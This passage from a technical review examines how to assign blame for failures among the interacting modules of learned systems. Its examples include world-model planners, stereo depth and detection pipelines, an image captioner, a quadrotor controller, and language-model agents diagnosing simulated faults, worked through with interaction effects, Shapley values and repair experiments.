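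*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also attributes failures to the score. Of three saved versions of LeWorldModel trained on Two-Room, the one with the least accurate predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) avoids part of the dispute by counting a failure as a search error only if another planner could avoid it with the same model, cost function and budget. By that definition, a misleading cost function counts as part of the model, and a search that also uses demonstrations isn't a fair comparison.

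You et al. examined why perfect predictions could lower the success rate in Two-Room. On goals 25 steps away, the planner with the original cost failed on 16 of 100 start-goal pairs when it used the simulator. With the learned dynamics model, it solved 11 of those 16. In all 11, the agent with perfect predictions stopped beside the doorway, at a point where the true cost rises before it falls towards the goal. They suggest that prediction errors sometimes gave moving forward a lower predicted cost than staying put. If so, the prediction errors offset the flaw in the cost by chance, because the cost is a distance formula with no weights that could have adapted to the dynamics model.

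Even a copy of the simulator needs checking. In Push-T, setting the positions and velocities doesn't restore the physics engine's internal state, so You et al. replayed every action since the start of the episode. Gao, Han et al. left Push-T out of their true-dynamics test because of a problem with its physics.

### Dividing the blame between two modules

You and colleagues also combined both replacements, which makes it possible to calculate how they interact. Let R be the agent's performance, and let A and B be two modules. Then

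interaction = R(both replaced) − R(A replaced) − R(B replaced) + R(neither replaced).

If the modules contribute independently, the interaction is zero. The calculation is the same as for the earlier swap between two training seeds, except that the replacement is now the simulator or a better cost function instead of a module from another agent.

For goals 75 steps away in Two-Room, the success rates over 100 pairs were:

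| Dynamics | Original cost | Graph cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24% | 94% |
| Simulator | 19% | 100% |

The interaction is 100 − 19 − 94 + 24 = 11 points. As a result, the blame depends on the order of the repairs:

| Order | Effect of replacing the dynamics | Effect of replacing the cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics first | −5 | +81 | +76 |
| Cost first | +6 | +70 | +76 |

Replacing the dynamics model first lowered success by 5 points, so an engineer who did this would conclude that the learned model was slightly better than a perfect one. One who replaced the cost first would conclude, from equally correct measurements, that the dynamics model caused every remaining failure. The 5-point drop comes from one planner run on each pair and could be partly noise, but success also fell at the two shorter distances. In Cube, with goals 100 steps away, the simulator added 7 points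 with the original cost and 24 with the graph cost.

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For two modules, A's share is

φ_A = ½[R(A) − R(neither)] + ½[R(both) − R(B)],

where R(A) means the performance with only A replaced. In Two-Room the dynamics model gets (−5 + 6)/2 = 0.5 points and the cost gets (81 + 70)/2 = 75.5. The shares always add up to the total improvement, here 76. With two modules, each one's share is its effect when replaced alone plus half of the interaction.

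That average hides the interaction. Replacing the dynamics model hurts with one cost and helps with the other, but a share of 0.5 makes it look as if the model hardly matters. For an extreme example, take the earlier pair of modules whose errors cancel, and suppose the agent scores 100 with both modules learned or both corrected, but 40 if only one is corrected. Each module's share is then (−60 + 60)/2 = 0, the same as if neither module affected the score. The interaction, however, is 120 for this pair and would be 0 for two modules that had no effect.

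An interaction can also be negative, when either repair makes the other unnecessary. Gao, Han and colleagues started the search from a demonstration and also added a second learned score for identifying promising actions. In Two-Room, success was 87.7% with neither change, 98.2% with the demonstration, 98.8% with the second score and 99.2% with both, so the interaction is −10.1 points. The demonstration adds 10.5 points if introduced first and 0.4 if introduced second, and its Shapley value of about 5.5 matches neither. Some of the negative interaction is a ceiling effect, since success can't exceed 100%.

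An interaction effect therefore doesn't prove co-adaptation, since it can come from a ceiling effect, a search that follows the cost, or errors that happen to cancel. The result also depends on the replacement. The graph cost is better than the original but not perfect, and a different cost would change how much of the performance loss is attributed to the dynamics model.

The combined test can show whether a new scorer works only by compensating for the dynamics model's errors. If it does, its advantage should disappear once predictions are perfect. With the simulator, the graph cost still beat the original by 16 to 81 points in eight of nine settings, so You and colleagues could rule out that explanation.

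### A critic that values the next observation

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language agent with a learned value function in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent's policy, critic and world model are separate sets of added weights on the same language model. The critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually succeed, which it learned from states the agent actually reached.

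For the test, they froze the policy and the critic. At every step the policy generated four candidate actions, and the agent took the one whose next state received the highest value from the critic. They varied only the source of the next observation.

| How the agent chose among the four actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no critic | 56.9% |
| Critic, next observation from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
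| Critic, next observation from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, true next observation | 70.4% |

The trained world model therefore gave most of the benefit of the true environment, even though it exactly predicted only 26% of the observations that revealed unseen objects, compared with 99.7% of those that followed from what the agent had already seen.

The remaining 4 points may come from a difference in the list of available actions rather than from errors in the world model. The true next state included an updated list, while the predicted state kept the old one. When the researchers gave the critic the true observation with the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with predictions. Replacing a module with the real environment can add information that the module was never meant to supply.

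True observations also don't correct the critic's own errors. The researchers compared pairs of actions from the same state, estimating each action's real chance of success by continuing from it several times. Given the true next states, the critic ranked only 57% of 195 pairs correctly. It ranked 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs where its two values were furthest apart.

The critic had trained on real states, so the simulator gave it familiar inputs in this experiment. The full training method uses the critic's values of predicted states as additional targets for the critic, so the world model's errors could affect what the critic learns. The frozen-critic test can't show whether they do.

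### Knowing the state but not the effect of an action

If replacing the learned model with the simulator improves performance, the learned predictions were bad, for at least two possible reasons. The encoder may have discarded information the task needs, or the dynamics model may have updated that information incorrectly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) separated these possibilities using three LeWorldModel agents trained on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

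Vakalis first trained a linear readout to recover task information from the latent states of real observations, and checked that it worked on new observations. The readout could also detect the real effect of different motor commands on the runner's speed, though not very precisely. After these checks, Vakalis gave the dynamics model the same commands, ran it for five steps, and compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

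The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming that the commands have no effect. The readout scored 0.58 to 0.61 on the current state, so the models held the task information. It scored 0.13 to 0.20 on the real effects of actions but between −6.33 and −3.36 on the predicted effects, which means the models' predictions were far worse than predicting no effect.

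A general check of the latent states would have missed this, because the predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction overall as the real one (cosine 0.85 to 0.89). But the part of the predicted change that the readout used for speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

None of five models of another design showed this severe failure on Cheetah, and only one of three LeWorldModel agents showed it on a task where a finger spins an object. In all of these models, though, the predicted effects were less accurate than those read from real outcomes.

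Reward predictions may not reveal errors in the dynamics. Vakalis also examined five sizes of TD-MPC2, whose world model and value head train together. On Cheetah, models with larger dynamics errors about task variables tended to earn lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while reward errors were small and nearly equal across sizes. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards, but it had the worst dynamics errors and its return collapsed. Five related models on one task are too few to establish a rule.

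*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a similar loss in one agent trained in a driving simulator. A classifier detected obstacles with an AUROC of 0.85 from latent states based on real observations, but its AUROC fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The paper attributes the whole decline to the dynamics model because the classifier stayed the same.

A classifier trained on encoded states could fail on predicted states even if they contain the same information, because they may store it differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ATM* that this can happen with actions. They trained one small network to recover the action from a real pair of successive latent states, and another to recover it from a pair whose second state was predicted. With some world models, the action was very easy to recover from predicted pairs, but the network trained on those pairs failed on real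 ones.

The two cases are equally harmful for a planner that measures the distance to an encoded goal image, because the goal is always in the encoder's code. A value head trained on predicted latent states could learn to interpret their code, but it might then have trouble with those the encoder produces from real observations.

### Inputs that the scorer never saw

Replacing the learned model with the true simulator makes the outcomes correct, but it also changes the inputs to a jointly trained value head, which now receives encodings of real observations instead of the dynamics model's predictions. If the two kinds of latent state lie in different regions, as they often do in MuZero, the new inputs may be unlike any the value head has scored at that point in a plan.

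Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 and another to a state worth 7, and the encoder maps these states to 10 and 7. The dynamics model instead predicts 12 for the first and 15 for the second. A value head trained only on these predictions can learn to output 22 − z, which gives the correct values of 10 and 7, so the agent chooses the first action. If the true simulator then replaces the dynamics model, the value head receives the correct encodings, 10 and 7, and outputs 12 and 15. The agent now chooses the second action, which is worse.

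The best reward model in Shooter could have this problem, because a perfect simulator would give it proper explosions as input, and the 7 × 5 dynamics model never produced those.

The risk depends on what the scorer trained on. *VPFlow* trains its encoder, dynamics model and value head together, using only value errors, but its loss covers the encoded current state as well as each predicted one. Its value head has therefore trained on encodings of real states, as MuZero's has. The planner may still try actions that the policy would avoid, which lead the simulator to real states unlike those in training. MuZero's value head seemed to make large errors on such states.

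A control experiment would distinguish the effect of unfamiliar inputs from other faults. Researchers would freeze the encoder, train a second value head on encodings of real outcomes, and test each head with the learned dynamics model and with the simulator. If the simulator improves results with the new head but worsens them with the old one, the old head had probably specialised in predicted latent states. If it improves results with neither, the search or the encoder is a more likely cause. None of these 2026 studies ran this control on a jointly trained value head.

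## When repairing one module makes the whole system worse

In the last example, a perfect dynamics model led the agent to a worse choice because the value head had only learned to score faulty predictions. Retraining the value head would fix this problem. But some repairs do harm that retraining can't undo, and others help without correcting the original fault.

The best evidence for both comes from two systems without a jointly trained world model and value head. One detects cars and pedestrians, using models trained one after another. The other flies a simulated quadrotor using a learned dynamics model, a separately trained wind estimator and a fixed scoring formula. Neither can show co-adaptation through shared gradients. But in each, as in a jointly trained agent, one module's output is another's input, so the effect of a repair depends on the modules around it.

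### Self-defeating improvements

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that lowers a model's own test loss but raises a downstream model's test loss, even after the downstream model retrains on the new outputs. The earlier example of cancelling errors doesn't meet this definition, because correcting the dynamics model makes the system worse only until the value head retrains.

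To see how harm can outlast retraining, let v be the upstream model, w the downstream model, and R the expected downstream loss on new data. Let w* be the best possible downstream predictor, w† the best one that works from v's output, and w_H the best of those that the downstream architecture can represent. The gap between R(w, v) and R(w*) is the sum of three errors:

upstream error = R(w†, v) − R(w*)

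approximation error = R(w_H, v) − R(w†, v)

estimation error = R(w, v) − R(w_H, v).

Upstream error grows when v's new output lacks something the downstream task needs. Suppose a model gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs the same features. A downstream model can't then use those features to tell breeds apart. Approximation error grows when the new output requires a more complicated downstream model than the architecture allows. For example, a linear classifier might separate two classes in v's distorted output but fail on a more accurate version where the boundary is curved. Estimation error grows when the best available downstream model becomes harder to find with the same training data.

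Retraining w with the same architecture can reduce only the estimation error. The other two errors remain no matter how much data the downstream model gets. A world model could cause the same problem, and DreamerV2's may have done so in Video Pinball by failing to represent the ball.

### Two detectors with complementary errors

If the downstream model depends on two upstream models, u and v, the best version of each depends on the other. Write v_u for the ideal partner for u. Part of the upstream error is then

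compatibility error = R(w†, u, v) − R(w†, u, v_u).

Updating u changes which partner would be ideal, so this error can rise even though v stays the same.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers whose errors are anti-correlated, meaning one tends to be right where the other is wrong. To add numbers to their example, suppose 10 of 20 photos show a pedestrian. Detector u finds five of the pedestrians, detector v finds the other five, and neither raises a false alarm, so each is right on 15 photos. A downstream model that receives only their yes-or-no outputs can get all 20 right by outputting yes whenever either detector does.

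Now replace u with a better detector that finds pedestrians 3 to 10 and is right on 18 photos. Both detectors now miss pedestrians 1 and 2. To the downstream model, those two photos look the same as the ten empty ones, and no retraining can separate them. One detector has improved from 75% to 90%, and the system has dropped from 100% to 90%. (Wu and colleagues describe their improved classifier as making no errors, but the downstream model could then simply copy it, so the example needs some errors to remain.)

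### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system. In it, one model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, or how far the pixel shifts between them. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so nearby objects have large disparities. A fixed procedure turns the depths into a cloud of 3D points, and separate models use the points and the images to detect cars and pedestrians.

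They trained one disparity model to minimise depth errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second had a lower disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained two detector designs on each model's output. The table shows average precision for 3D detection, where higher is better.

| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
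| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

When the same detections were scored from a bird's-eye view, all four results fell, including Frustum PointNet's for pedestrians, from 50.49 to 48.29. True disparities raised every score a lot, so more accurate input helps eventually, but not at every step.

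For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away. However, the car scores fell by only about one point and have no error bars.

The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved. But the detector also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. Wu and colleagues think this made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved disparity model gave better results with both designs.

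This change recovered most of what Point-RCNN had lost with the improved disparity model, raising its score from 27.64 to 34.20, close to its original 34.42. Frustum PointNet did gain, from 43.02 to 46.14. The remedy for Point-RCNN was in the detector's training data, although the new disparity model would have seemed to be at fault because nothing else had changed when the score dropped.

Letting the detectors' gradients reach the disparity model might remove some of these mismatches. Wu and colleagues warn that it won't fix them all, because downstream tasks can conflict. Here the car detector mostly needs accuracy far away, while the pedestrian score depends on accuracy nearby.

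### Blame when the inputs are already wrong

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied an image captioner with three modules in sequence. A visual detector lists words for what is in a photo, a language model writes candidate captions from those words without access to the photo, and a reranker picks one. For one photo, the system produced a caption about a blender sitting on a cake, although the photo contained no blender. The detector had listed one with a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nushi and colleagues conclude that a single module can't be blamed without first separating its own faults from those in its inputs.

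Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare this with tax software. If the deductions are wrong, an engineer checks whether they are correct for the income figure the deductions module received. If they are, the module that computed the income is at fault. This works because a specification defines the right output for any input, including a wrong one. No specification defines the right sentence for a list containing an imaginary blender, just as Shooter's rules defined no reward for a malformed explosion.

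Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each module's output, then fed the corrections to the rest of the system without retraining it. The share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% when workers corrected the detector's output, to 59.3% for the language model, to 73.6% for the reranker, and to 86.9% for all three. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

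The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from all the corrections together, so on average the modules interacted little. Individual photos could differ greatly from this average. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer next to a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely and added a person.

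### A quadrotor with the wrong mass

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, tested repairs to a system closer to a model-based agent. A learned dynamics model predicts a simulated quadrotor's flight, and a planner uses a fixed formula to score 512 candidate command sequences over the next second. A flight succeeds if the quadrotor reaches its goal within 12 seconds without a collision.

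The dynamics model takes the vehicle's mass and thrust strength as inputs. Min and colleagues set the mass input 10% too high and the thrust input 10% too low, without changing the vehicle. Acceleration from thrust is thrust divided by mass, so the model predicted 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the true value. The success rate fell from 69% to 8%.

They then trained another version of the model with random errors of up to 20% in these two inputs, keeping the real outcomes as targets. It succeeded on 65% of flights with the same wrong calibration and 68% with the correct one. But in a test with noisy, delayed position readings, it did worse than the original, at 66% compared with 73%.

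This repair worked even though the calibration was still wrong, because the new model relied less on the calibration. The same calibration error now shifted the model's predicted positions by about 9 cm instead of 62 cm. Scrambling the record of recent motion shifted them by 15 cm instead of 2 cm, so the new model relied more on that record. An engineer who didn't know about the calibration error could easily have concluded that the original dynamics model caused the crashes.

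### The better repair depends on where the fault goes

The quadrotor has no wind sensor, so a separate network estimates the wind from recent motion and commands and from the mass and thrust values. Min and colleagues trained a second version of this network with random calibration errors and compared the two versions in strong wind, using the original kind of calibration error.

| Where the calibration error goes | Ordinary estimator | Estimator trained with uncertain inputs |
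|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.0% | 57.3% |
| Wind estimator only | 49.3% | 56.0% |
| Wind estimator and dynamics model | 67.0% | 56.0% |

The uncertainty-trained version does 6.7 points better when the calibration error reaches only the wind estimator, but 11.0 points worse when both modules read the same wrong calibration, as they would if it came from one shared source. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The uncertainty-trained version also does 9.7 points worse when the calibration is correct. Even if the error only ever reached the estimator, it would have to be present on about 59% of flights before this repair improved results on average.

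The preference reverses because the ordinary estimator's error offsets the dynamics model's error. For example, a simple disturbance observer with no learned weights treats any acceleration that its physics formula doesn't account for as wind. Suppose thrust contributes an acceleration of 10 and wind contributes −1, so the vehicle accelerates at 9. With the wrong calibration, the observer calculates 8.2 from thrust and attributes the remaining 0.8 to wind. A dynamics model with the same wrong calibration adds 8.2 and 0.8 and correctly predicts 9, while one with the correct calibration adds 10 and 0.8 and predicts 10.8.

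Min and colleagues looked for this pattern in recorded flights, using a simplified formula to combine the wind estimate with the other forces. With the ordinary estimator, the typical acceleration error was 1.10 m/s² when both modules had the correct calibration, 1.93 when only the estimator's was wrong, 1.84 when only the dynamics formula's was wrong, and 1.00 when both were wrong. In the last case, the wind term alone was still off by 1.83, so the wind estimate had barely improved. The uncertainty-trained estimator reacted less to the calibration error and so offset less of it, and its acceleration error was 1.57 when both calibrations were wrong.

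The disturbance observer showed a similar pattern in flight, with success rates of 66%, 44% and 63% in the three conditions. Two modules' errors can therefore cancel without joint training when both use the same wrong number.

This explanation may be incomplete. The learned dynamics model's full 20-step predictions did not detectably improve when both modules shared the error. With the opposite calibration error, the estimators ranked the same way in each condition, but the differences under faulty calibration could have been due to chance. The study covers only one simulated vehicle and one planner.

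### A useful repair and a located cause

If a system improves after one module is repaired, the repair helped that combination of modules under the test conditions, but that module may not have been the original cause of the problem.

In the fork example, the robot's dynamics model might wrongly predict that the left branch leads to the charger. An engineer lowers the value head's score for that predicted state from 10 to 5. The left branch now scores 0.729 × 5 ≈ 3.6, less than the right branch's 5.37, so the robot goes right and finds the charger. The repair corrects this choice but leaves the dynamics model wrong. At another fork, where the model correctly predicts the charger, the robot may now pass the charger by because the value head scores it too low.

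*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents could diagnose and repair simulated networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault. The agents ran experiments, named the fault, and then tried to restore the network's healthy behaviour. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 networks, but they scored only 55% and 35% on naming the fault. One likely reason is that changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it.

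A module can still be faulty even if correcting it makes the whole system worse. In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) examined database repairs in which a language model chose which rows to change and how to change them. Correcting only how the rows were changed made 17 of 108 repairs worse, and in all 17 the model had selected rows that didn't need repair. In one, the model had selected too many rows and reduced their amounts by 7.7%. Substituting the correct reduction of 25.4% fixed the faulty rows but did more damage to the others. In six of 114 traffic-model repairs, correcting either part alone made the result worse, but correcting both improved it.

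### Tests that support the stronger claim

A repair should first outperform a rerun without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restored failed runs of language-model agents to an earlier step, replaced one action and let the agent continue. Repeating the agent's original action at a random step, with no repair, still led to success 27.7% of the time. For a retrained value head, the equivalent control is to retrain it for just as long without the supposed fix.

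Passing this control still doesn't single out a cause, because repairs at different steps can each improve the outcome. In one failed run, most of the diagnosing models rewrote an email at step 43, which led to success in four or five of five continuations, compared with one for the original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five, compared with none for the original action.

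The next test measures the interaction effect, as in the Two-Room comparison, to check whether the repair helps only when another module's error is present. Based on the quadrotor results, if two modules share an input, the suspected fault should reach both of them in this test.

It also helps to find an observation for which the competing explanations predict different results. In the fork example, the engineer could put the robot in the storeroom and use the value head to score the real observation. A high score would suggest that the value head is at fault. If the score is correct and the dynamics model had predicted the charger, that would suggest the dynamics model is at fault, although a flexible value head might still make separate errors on predicted states.

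Such evidence is easy to misread. In the gene networks where experiments could rule out a competing explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions but named the right fault in only 30% of those. They did much better when Gogleva and colleagues told them what each explanation predicted. An engineer should probably write down what each explanation predicts before running the test.

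Changing the suspected part in both directions may also help identify the fault. Agents that had both raised and lowered the faulty gene's activity found it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. This correlation may not be causal, since agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly. For a dynamics model, the equivalent would be to make the suspected prediction error larger as well as smaller, and check whether the failure changes with it.

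Fault injection gives stronger evidence because the cause is known. Researchers can put the suspected fault into a healthy agent, see whether the same failure appears, and then do the same with other possible faults. They can also test a diagnostic method on injected faults before trusting it.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, inserted a wrong fact at a known step of an agent's multi-step information search, let the agent continue, and then tried to find the fault by repairing one step at a time. When the fault was at the second step, repairing a step while keeping the later ones fixed located it in 59% of 51 failures. Repairing a step and letting the agent redo everything after it located the fault in only 14%. The search tried the first step first, and redoing the run from there could also remove the fault at the second step.

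Keeping the later steps fixed can also hide the true cause of a failure. Repairing that cause may change nothing because the later steps still contain its effects, while repairing one of those steps may restore success. Researchers face the same choice after repairing a world model, when they can either freeze the value head or retrain it. The results can differ, so both are worth reporting.

Sometimes no available test can identify the fault. In seven of the 60 gene networks that Gogleva and colleagues analysed, no permitted experiment could separate the true fault from at least one alternative. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. Where feasible, the system replays a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and it keeps a "multi-cause or unknown label" if that doesn't isolate the cause.
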